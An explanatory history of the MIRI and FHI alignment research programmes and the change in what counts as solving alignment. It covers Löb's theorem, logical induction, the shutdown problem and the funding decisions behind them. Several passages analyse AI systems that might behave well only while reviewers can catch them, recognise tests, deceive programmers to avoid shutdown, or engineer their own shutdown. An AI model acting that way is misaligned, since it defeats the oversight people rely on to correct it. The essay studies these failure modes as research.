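# The decline of theory-first alignment organizations and the change in what counts as solving alignment

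## The organizations, their standard and the question of cause

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The problem is mild with a weak system, because the people in charge can see what it is doing and correct or replace it. It gets harder as systems become better than their supervisors at planning, writing software and acting over long periods. Researchers disagree about both how to solve the problem and what would count as solving it. A success criterion is a statement of what someone would have to show before alignment counts as solved, for one system or in general.

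The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at the University of Oxford, argued early for a strict criterion for solving alignment. Their leading thinkers held that people should understand an AI more capable than themselves, and know it to be safe, before they run it. In 2024 MIRI parted with the team that did its most theoretical work, and Oxford closed FHI. By then most of the field's money and staff had gone to experiments on existing models, which researchers judged by more modest criteria. Whether the institutions' decline caused this change in criteria depends partly on what kind of organizations they were, and they were less alike than their shared reputation suggests.

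### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and he turned the institute towards what he then called the Friendly AI problem. For some years its staff mainly wrote for the public, courted intellectuals and helped to run a conference, the Singularity Summit.

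MIRI turned to research in 2013, when it also took its present name. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, described the new programme as "highly theoretical". Its subject was agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to reason, decide and hold goals, which MIRI began as groundwork for alignment. A typical question is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The part that seeks a complete, principled account of good reasoning and decision-making is called highly reliable agent design. MIRI added a machine learning agenda in 2016 and some engineering projects later, but it remained a theory-first organization, one that puts concepts and proofs about intelligent agents ahead of experiments on current models.

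MIRI (2019) gave the reason for that order in a fundraising appeal from the institute's best years, which asked readers to imagine living in a world without calculus and knowing only that something was missing. The staff believed that AI developers similarly lacked core concepts they would need to align their systems, and that no amount of diligence with the existing concepts would make up for this. They even employed a well-known programmer, Edward Kmett, to work on programming languages that would be efficient and allow strong formal guarantees about what a program does.

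This was a small operation. MIRI expected its research team to reach 20 people in February 2020, after two years of fast growth, and its 2019 budget was around $6 million, most of it for salaries. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, according to MIRI (2024), and late that year the institute began to scale back its alignment research. MIRI (2024) reported in its newsletter that the agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. The institute carried on with the new purpose of persuading governments and the public to halt the development of frontier AI.

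### FHI

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. A small part of a gift from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, then the largest in the university's history, paid for a few researchers for three years. The institute lasted nineteen years. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of Bostrom's earliest hires, counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period and around 40 staff at the peak, just before the pandemic.

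FHI's first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement, not alignment. AI became a major subject only after Bostrom started a book on existential risks, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and found that the chapter on AI had grown too long. That chapter became the bestseller *Superintelligence*. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* summarizes the book's warning: building superintelligent AI is likely to be humanity's final act, for good or ill. While Bostrom was writing the book, FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.

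Even after that, alignment was one of many interests at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Its researchers estimated the natural rate of human extinction, drew up a roadmap for copying a human brain into a computer, advised governments on pandemics and asked why no one has found extraterrestrial life. FHI's closing page lists about sixty key papers. Eight are listed under AI safety, and two of those are surveys of expert predictions about AI progress. FHI's largest team ever worked on AI governance, the rules and institutions around AI, and had already left the university to become an independent organization when FHI closed.

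FHI also did empirical work on alignment, and Ough counts its researchers among the first anywhere to do so. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it further. Owain Evans helped build a widely used test of whether models answer truthfully. Both contributions belong to the experimental style that later dominated the field.

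The two institutes overlapped. Yudkowsky spoke at an FHI conference on catastrophic risk, and a blog that FHI helped start gave rise to LessWrong, the forum where much of MIRI's thinking appeared. Armstrong also wrote with MIRI researchers on how to build an AI that accepts correction. But for most of its research years, MIRI had a programme devoted to making strict criteria attainable. FHI gave a salary, an Oxford affiliation and freedom from teaching to people who took such criteria seriously, but also to people working on quite different things. Sandberg describes its usual practice as finding a neglected topic, showing that researchers could make progress on it, and then leaving it to others. The loss of FHI therefore removed institutional support and a source of prestige, while MIRI's change of direction ended the main organized attempt to do the theoretical work.

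### What each standard requires

MIRI's older mission statement, preserved in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, committed the institute to building "formal tools for the clean design and analysis" of AI systems with general abilities. The phrase reflects a view that developers should meet demanding criteria. Before anyone runs such a system, they should be able to explain why it is safe, well enough to justify confidence, and the explanation should still hold when the system becomes more capable than its overseers. The explanation must come first because of a worry that a system with the wrong aims, once more capable than its overseers, might hide those aims or resist correction, leaving developers no chance to learn from the mistake.

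Most alignment researchers now use working criteria that require evidence that a particular system, in a particular use, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers can present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Working criteria suit prosaic alignment, research that assumes people will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods and tries to align the resulting systems.

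An invented example shows how much the two standards can differ. A power company wants an AI agent to maintain the software that controls a regional grid. Its engineers give the agent 400 test jobs in which it could slip in a damaging change, and it never does. If the jobs are independent of one another and typical of real work, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent would attempt sabotage in fewer than about 0.75 per cent of jobs. (At a rate p, the chance of 400 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^400, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.75 per cent.) The engineers then plant damaging changes of their own, and a second AI model and a human reviewer together catch 95 per cent of them. Multiplying 0.75 per cent by the 5 per cent they miss gives a chance of less than 1 in 2,500 that any one job ends with sabotage in place. Manual breakers limit the worst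 outcome to a blackout of several hours.

That is a decent safety case, and on the working criteria the company can go ahead. It fails the demanding criteria because nobody at the company can explain why the agent behaved well. Training may have given the agent an aim that amounts to keeping the grid running. Or it may have given the agent some other aim, and enough understanding of its situation to see that a reviewer would probably catch any sabotage. Either kind of agent would produce the same 400 clean results, and they would behave differently only where review fails. Running 4,000 clean tests instead of 400 would cut the 0.75 per cent figure to 0.075 per cent, but it wouldn't help the engineers tell which agent they have.

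The figures also go out of date quickly. The catch rate of 95 in 100 won't apply to next year's model if it writes changes that no reviewer can follow, and the sabotage rate won't apply if the model can recognize a test. To satisfy the demanding criteria, the company would need to explain how the agent came by its aims and what would make it keep or drop them, well enough to predict how it would behave without reviewers.

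Defenders of the working criteria can reply that next year's model will get its own tests and its own safety case. Nobody has met the demanding criteria for any powerful AI system, and a company that waited for someone to do so would give up the agent's benefits for an unknown time. Much of the disagreement is about whether testing each new model in this way can keep working indefinitely. It can if oversight methods keep pace with the models and failures stay small enough to learn from. Someone who expects a model to become too capable for its overseers, and the first serious failure to be irreversible, will think a run of good safety cases gives false comfort.

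### Standing and argument

Criteria can lose support in a field for reasons unrelated to their merits. Institutional standing consists of money, posts, recruits and the attention of influential people, and is distinct from the strength of anyone's arguments. An organization can also keep its standing while the research it once did loses nearly all of its own. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records the most successful fundraiser in the institute's history, at $3.4 million, followed by $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. But these donors were backing an organization devoted to policy and public persuasion, where, according to MIRI (2025), in-house technical alignment research continued only in "a small amount",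 so MIRI's finances don't show what happened to agent foundations.

There are three broad ways to explain why the demanding criteria gave way, and they differ over what came first.

The demanding criteria may have declined because they lost their backers. Researchers learn what counts as a good result from the people who hire, fund, teach and review them. When theorists who apply the demanding criteria lose their posts, fewer newcomers work under those criteria and more learn the habits of whoever is still hiring, even if no one has refuted the criteria. If this is what happened, money and posts should have moved before the criteria changed, and the demanding criteria should survive where someone still funds work under them.

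Or perhaps critics won the argument against the criteria, and backers moved their money as a result. Critics might have shown that a theory of ideal agents could never explain a real system, or that developers can reach safety by steady improvement without a full explanation. In that case, the objections should predate the shift in funding, and researchers with secure posts should have changed their minds too. MIRI concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. That is a judgement about whether anyone will meet the demanding criteria in time, and it is compatible with thinking the criteria correct. MIRI's leaders evidently do think so, since they concluded from the slow progress that governments should suspend frontier AI research.

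The last explanation is that a common cause produced both the organizations' decline and the change in criteria. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, produces capable systems whose inner workings nobody designed. Its success gave funders and recruits real models to experiment on and gave companies a reason to hire those recruits, which drew people and money away from theory. It also made the demanding criteria look harder to meet, because a theory of ideal reasoning is hard to apply directly to a trained network. Over the same years, timelines, or estimates of how long it will take AI to match or surpass people, shortened. A researcher who expects such systems in five years has more reason to settle for the available evidence than one who expects them in fifty. If deep learning and shorter timelines were the main causes, the field would have changed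 its criteria even if MIRI and FHI had kept all their positions and grants.

These explanations can mix. A programme can lose its funding because its argument is weak, and may then have nobody left to improve the argument. Neither institution's history clearly separates the two explanations. The decision to close FHI came from within Oxford, and Ough reports that the reason the university gave Bostrom was a lack of administrative capacity, so the loss of standing did not obviously begin with anyone's opinion of alignment theory. The closure could therefore be good evidence of what happens when backers disappear, but FHI did so much besides alignment that the effect on the field's criteria is hard to isolate. The criteria were central at MIRI, but its leaders wound down the research themselves, and they still had money. Five months after the agent foundations team left, MIRI projected year-end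 reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. If lost standing explains what happened at MIRI, the loss must have been one of recruits, influence or confidence in the programme.

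## What the theoretical programme required and what it proved

### The technical agenda

MIRI based its research programme on a short technical report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The report names three challenges for anyone who builds an AI that surpasses people at general reasoning. The developers need an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and a way to specify goals worth pursuing. Because their early versions will contain mistakes, they also need an agent that helps them fix those mistakes instead of resisting.

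Soares and Fallenstein didn't think tests alone could show developers whether they had succeeded. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found this trick in a simulation that modelled only the features people thought relevant. A system smarter than its designers would have many more such options, and the designers would have less idea what to test for.

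The agenda required a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. Developers should be able to state exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and explain why this particular system solves it. The explanation had to wait until there was a design for smarter-than-human AI, but stating the problem was a theoretical question that people could study at once. MIRI's theorems address that question, and none of them was meant to certify a real system.

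The model for this was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer can use the description to understand what a practical shortcut is approximating, and so has some basis for trusting it. The idea wasn't obvious before Shannon. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. This was a much larger job, because chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and they would have to supply the equivalent of both.

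They wanted to start with problems on which someone could make progress immediately, which few others were studying, and which would help with alignment more than with building powerful AI in general. They also wanted problems that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. A capable system could improve another system's eyesight without much risk, but a system with reasons to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to work out how to remove those reasons. The agenda allowed people to build AI systems before the theory was complete. Those early systems could do some of the remaining research, provided people understood enough to trust the systems' work.

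Most of the problems that met these tests fell under highly reliable agent design. One was how to define an ideal learner that is part of the world it predicts. The standard mathematical account, due to Ray Solomonoff, places the learner outside that world, connected to it by a single channel. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world, and nobody had worked out an equivalent account for that case. Goals are also hard to specify, because if developers define a goal in terms of atoms and the agent later adopts a quantum theory of matter, it needs a way to identify what corresponds to an atom in the new theory.

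Another problem was defining a good decision. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it took actions it won't take. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it, even though the copy will make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a system could become very powerful while using a faulty method like this, and could then act badly even with good goals.

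### The Löbian obstacle

The best-known problem in the agenda is how an AI can trust its successors. An AI that improves itself must judge each successor before running it. It can't do this by predicting everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. So the AI must base its approval on general facts about how the successor reasons.

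*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest agent of this kind reasons in a formal theory T, made up of the basic axioms of arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. It takes an action only if T proves that the action will achieve the agent's goal.

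Suppose this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The parent doesn't know what the successor will do. It does know that whatever the successor does, T will have proved that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the parent has to get from "T proves that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal". People make that step without a thought for any theory they trust. The parent must make it inside T, so for the relevant statements φ, T has to prove:

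*If T proves φ, then φ.*

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, says that a theory T containing basic arithmetic can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that such a theory can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ, because if T did, φ would be true. Since the enlarged theory is inconsistent only if T proves φ, the enlarged theory thereby proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

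The parent agent can therefore rely on a successor's conclusion only if it has already reached the same conclusion itself. It would have to check each of the successor's actions beforehand, which the Vingean principle rules out. Even if the successor has no defect and reasons exactly as the parent does, the parent can't approve it.

A chain of theories avoids the obstacle. It begins with a theory T0. T1 is T0 plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ". T2 is T1 plus the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T5 can approve a successor that reasons in T4, because T5 contains exactly the axioms needed to trust T4. That successor can approve one that reasons in T3. No theory in the chain includes these axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't interfere.

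The chain ends at T0, where the last agent can't approve any successor. An agent that started at T100 and rewrote itself once a day would be stuck after a hundred days, and starting at T1000 would only delay this. Each generation also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent did, so an agent that is supposed to be improving itself would lose mathematical strength with every rewrite. For example, an agent using T5 can prove that T4 is consistent, but its successor, which uses T4, can't.

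The result showed that a very natural account of how a reasoner could trust its own kind of reasoning doesn't work. It guaranteed nothing about real systems, since nobody planned to build an AI that acts only on proofs. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that the difficulty might look like a by-product of formal logic, because practical agents will have to reason with probabilities. But they argued that engineers already use formal logic where they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and that much of the same difficulty reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

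Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. Suppose two programs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Each program's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem resolves the circularity. One can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate, and Löb's theorem turns that into a proof that they cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein cite work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who built agents of this kind that cooperate reliably and that an opponent can't exploit.

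### Logical induction

An agent whose trust came in degrees might not need the all-or-nothing step from "proved" to "true". But degrees of belief about mathematics were also a problem. For example, if it is true that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that claim follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement is always at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't done the calculation should say about 10 per cent, but standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer.

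*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) dealt with this by treating a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which the reasoner must buy or sell that share. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences.

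A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit, which means that it risks a limited amount and can make unlimited gains.

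The logical induction criterion says that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner that satisfies it is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader has only a limited sum at stake until the prover publishes the sentence, and after that every purchase brings a certain profit of 50 cents. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't leave the price at 50 cents. The same sort of argument rules out subtler mistakes. If the price of a sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices must converge. A trader doesn't have to know what a sentence means to profit. If shares in a statement and its negation together cost well under a dollar, it can buy both and wait.

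The main theorem is that logical inductors exist and that a computer can run one. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that combines the orders of many traders and searches for prices at which they have almost nothing to gain. This is difficult because the prices depend on the orders and the orders depend on the prices. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so everyone should buy it, and false otherwise, so everyone should sell it. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

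Many good properties follow from the single criterion. In the limit, a logical inductor's beliefs are fully consistent. A reasoner could get all the theorems right just by waiting for their proofs, but a logical inductor learns much earlier. Suppose an efficient program can list an endless series of theorems whose proofs are enormously long. The price that a logical inductor sets on day n for the nth theorem approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof won't appear until much later. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, its probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This resembles the trust that the tiling agents lacked, although it concerns beliefs rather than actions.

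This is probably the most complete thing the programme produced, because it states a standard for one part of good reasoning and proves that an algorithm meets it. It is still far from a usable guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues described the algorithm's running time as "abysmal". Its good properties appear only in the limit, and no computation can determine in general how long they take to appear, so the theorem gives a developer no reason to trust an actual system's beliefs at any given time. There is also no way to direct the algorithm's effort towards a particular question. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents the criterion as only a partial solution.

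Garrabrant and colleagues hoped logical induction would be useful in the way Solomonoff's account of ideal prediction was. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is common in machine learning. They also hoped engineers could one day relate a practical system's shortcuts to an ideal procedure known to behave well. Their paper does not do this for any practical system.

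### Self-trust with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong of FHI observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that an agent with degrees of belief might be able to trust its successors, but Armstrong didn't prove that any such agent does. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched some first theorems about such trust.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which the programmer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew what situation it would face. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary decision-maker who sees heads will refuse, because paying can now only lose it money.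 Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, and an updateless agent sticks to that policy. Because the agent already does what it would have bound itself to do, it seems to have little reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues proved that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy at once, meaning a response to every situation it could ever meet, and if its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. They found the theorem unsatisfying because such an agent settles all its future choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self's reasoning.

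Demski and colleagues then considered an agent that chooses one action at a time. It knows the rule by which it will make later decisions but not what it will do, so it has to trust its later choices in the way the Vingean principle requires. The theorem holds, but only under severe assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best choice would, before it knows what its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that this assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle again.

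Logical induction, perhaps the obvious way to replace these assumptions with realistic reasoning, doesn't fit easily with updatelessness. An updateless agent acts on what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor has done little computation and its beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues outline some repairs, one of them based on unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat, and conjecture that these will lead to a better theorem. They write that theorems of this kind still have "a long way to go" before they are useful in practice.

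### The shutdown problem

The agenda's demand for tolerance of error led to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper by three MIRI researchers and Armstrong. It called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Most goals give an agent a reason not to cooperate, because it will usually achieve less of its current goal if people switch it off or change that goal.

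Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no motive to deceive or to disable an off switch, so they rejected adding penalties for those actions. A penalty leaves the motive in place and gives the agent a reason to search for kinds of manipulation that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

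They studied a small version of the problem. An agent takes an action, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain errors, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent

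- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to stop anyone pressing it;
- has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to;
- builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise pursues U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N when nobody has pressed the button and U_S when somebody has. Whether it works depends on the size of the reward for shutting down. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 units, and that the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent expects 6 units. It could raise that to 8.3 by giving up 1 unit of normal work to deceive the programmers and cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15. It could raise that to 18.9 by giving up the same unit to alarm the programmers and increase the chance of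 a press to 90 per cent. To remove both incentives, shutting down must be worth about the same as carrying on, which is 10 units here. The programmers can't fix the reward at 10, because the value of carrying on changes with the agent's circumstances.

A technique called utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. *Utility indifference*, a reference article on LessWrong, traces it to an FHI technical report by Armstrong and describes that report as the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives U_S plus a correction f if someone presses the button. For a first action a,

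f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

where E stands for the expected value. The correction pays the agent whatever it would have expected to gain from normal work, and takes away whatever it expects to gain from shutting down. Its prospects are then equally good whether or not anyone presses the button.

Soares and colleagues proved some encouraging things about this agent. It shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything, however small, merely to make a press more or less likely. But the same algebra shows that it ranks its first actions only by E[U_N | not pressed, a], so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. This leads to two failures.

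One problem concerns the other agents it builds. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on a shutdown command would take slightly longer. It won't do this, because any delay counts against it under U_N, and the correction cancels whatever it would lose under U_S by leaving the machines running after a shutdown, however dangerous they are.

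The other failure is that the agent has a reason to influence when the button is pressed. Suppose it will see the result of a coin toss, and that under U_N heads is worth 10 units and tails nothing. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The average over the unpressed cases is then 10, so the agent builds the arm, which breaks the requirement that it shouldn't cause a press. By similar reasoning it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, which breaks the requirement that it shouldn't prevent one. The same incentive might lead an agent that can't reach its own button to commit itself to doing damage whenever events go badly under U_N, so that people will shut it down.

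Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of hypothetical reasoning might solve the coin problem. They were more worried about the building site, because compensating the agent for what it loses on shutdown is exactly what makes it indifferent. Armstrong's version avoids that failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues also found their requirements hard to make precise, since nobody had said how much useful work an agent should give up to keep its off switch working, or what shutting down means for a system in the middle of constructing a building. They concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

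The paper clearly stated a problem and proved that one appealing solution doesn't work. Even a full solution would have applied to an agent with an explicit utility function, and whether this kind of theory carries over to trained neural networks is a separate dispute. Later mathematical work confirmed that indifference removes an agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but gives it no reason to maintain the shutdown machinery.

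Philosophers have since taken up the problem. *Corrigibility* warns that an AI that values being shut down might misbehave to make that happen, as in the example where shutting down is worth 20. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that designers can overcome this difficulty and that such an AI is worth considering. Another proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time, so that they have no preference about when they stop. Theorems about how such agents would behave assume that training has produced these preferences, and someone would still have to establish that for any particular system.

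### Values, and what would have counted as finishing

The agenda raised questions about how to specify good goals but produced hardly any results. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an AI that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Understanding what its operators meant wouldn't stop such an AI, just as knowing roughly what sexual pleasure is for in evolutionary terms doesn't stop people from using contraceptives. The AI has to be built to pursue what the operators meant.

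Since nobody can write out human intentions in full, the agenda proposed that an AI should learn them from examples. But an AI shown many scenes of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad" might learn the simplest lesson, that humanlike figures should look happy, and manufacture cheerful puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that would notice that its examples didn't settle whether the figures had to be human, and ask. They had no general method for building one.

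The programme had a recognizable end point, though nobody got near it. It first required an exact account of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, makes good decisions with limited computing power, builds only successors it has reason to trust, accepts correction, and learns what its operators value. Researchers then had to show that an actual machine fits this account closely enough for people to rely on it.

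Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, later described what the second half might involve for AI systems that people train without understanding them. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) describes practical evidence of understanding. Researchers would be able to write small programs by hand that do things only trained systems could do before, and to predict a system's strange failures in advance. Several teams with those abilities would have competing theories of how AI minds change as they grow. A developer would get a licence to build something more capable only if it understood the system in detail and had a solid case that the step wouldn't be catastrophic. Soares thought the field was nowhere close to theories that accurately predict even what researchers see in the laboratory.

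Soares also expected such a theory to face a test that nobody could rehearse, when an AI first has a real chance to take power. As with the agent on the power grid, an AI's good behaviour while people can still step in is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. A good theory of cognition might let researchers predict the difference, but they would be relying on it in conditions where no one had checked it. Newton's mechanics, for example, passed many kinds of tests for two centuries but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

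That example supports the demanding criteria but also counts against them, because a theory could give people good reason to be confident before they run a system and still be wrong about the situation that matters most. Soares's answer was to rely on the theory as little as possible by giving the first powerful AI the smallest task that would make a real difference. He compared this to Newton's mechanics, which is good enough to put a satellite into orbit.

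## How the largest funder decided how much theory to support

MIRI's theorems were hard for a donor to value because they belonged to no established academic field and had no practical use yet. Open Philanthropy tried to judge their worth and published its reasons at unusual length. Some of its reasons concern the research, such as whether a theory of ideal reasoning could apply to real AI systems. Others concern MIRI's standing, such as who endorsed the institute and what a large grant would signal.

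### The 2012 critique and the missing endorsements

Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, first assessed MIRI while at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute and suggested that donors would probably serve its mission better by withholding their money.

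Karnofsky's first objection was to establishing safety by theory alone. He imagined that the institute had built a superhuman AI and had a formal argument that its goals were safe, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if the institute switched the AI on. The proof could contain a mistake, or its definition of safety could leave something out. The AI could also misunderstand the world in a way that caused no trouble until it had made large changes. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would depend entirely on an untested theory.

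The objection is a good reason not to rely on a proof alone, but it doesn't address the institute's worry about a first failure that nobody could correct. Karnofsky's answer to that worry was to build a different kind of system, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought developers could keep even a very intelligent AI as a tool, which would have no motive to mislead anyone and could help people work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on why this wouldn't work. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that the institute had not answered the point in clear writing.

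Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* later described how Karnofsky had arrived at these arguments. When he first met MIRI's ideas in 2007, he felt unqualified to judge them, so he treated the lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise as "the most important data point". He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and he looked for one. The distinction between tools and agents later looked like a good candidate, because MIRI's supporters had no convincing reply to it and his friends in technical jobs found it natural.

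The institute understood that endorsements mattered. In an interview that GiveWell (2011) published, the institute's representatives mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor. GiveWell's interviewer answered that talking to Tallinn might help change his own mind.

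Karnofsky changed his mind about the importance of AI risk between 2012 and 2015. After moving to San Francisco, he met people who worked in machine learning and learned that their colleagues mostly had no definite objections to MIRI's concerns, but took no interest in them or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a bigger difference. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it was widely praised. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Progress in deep learning also weakened that argument by suggesting that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people might not be able to follow an AI's reasoning.

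Karnofsky concluded that no existing field had expertise in the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He resolved to be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument. His blog summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, appeared on 6 September 2016, the same day MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy.

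### The first grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant in its history and hoped it would help double the research team. But Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

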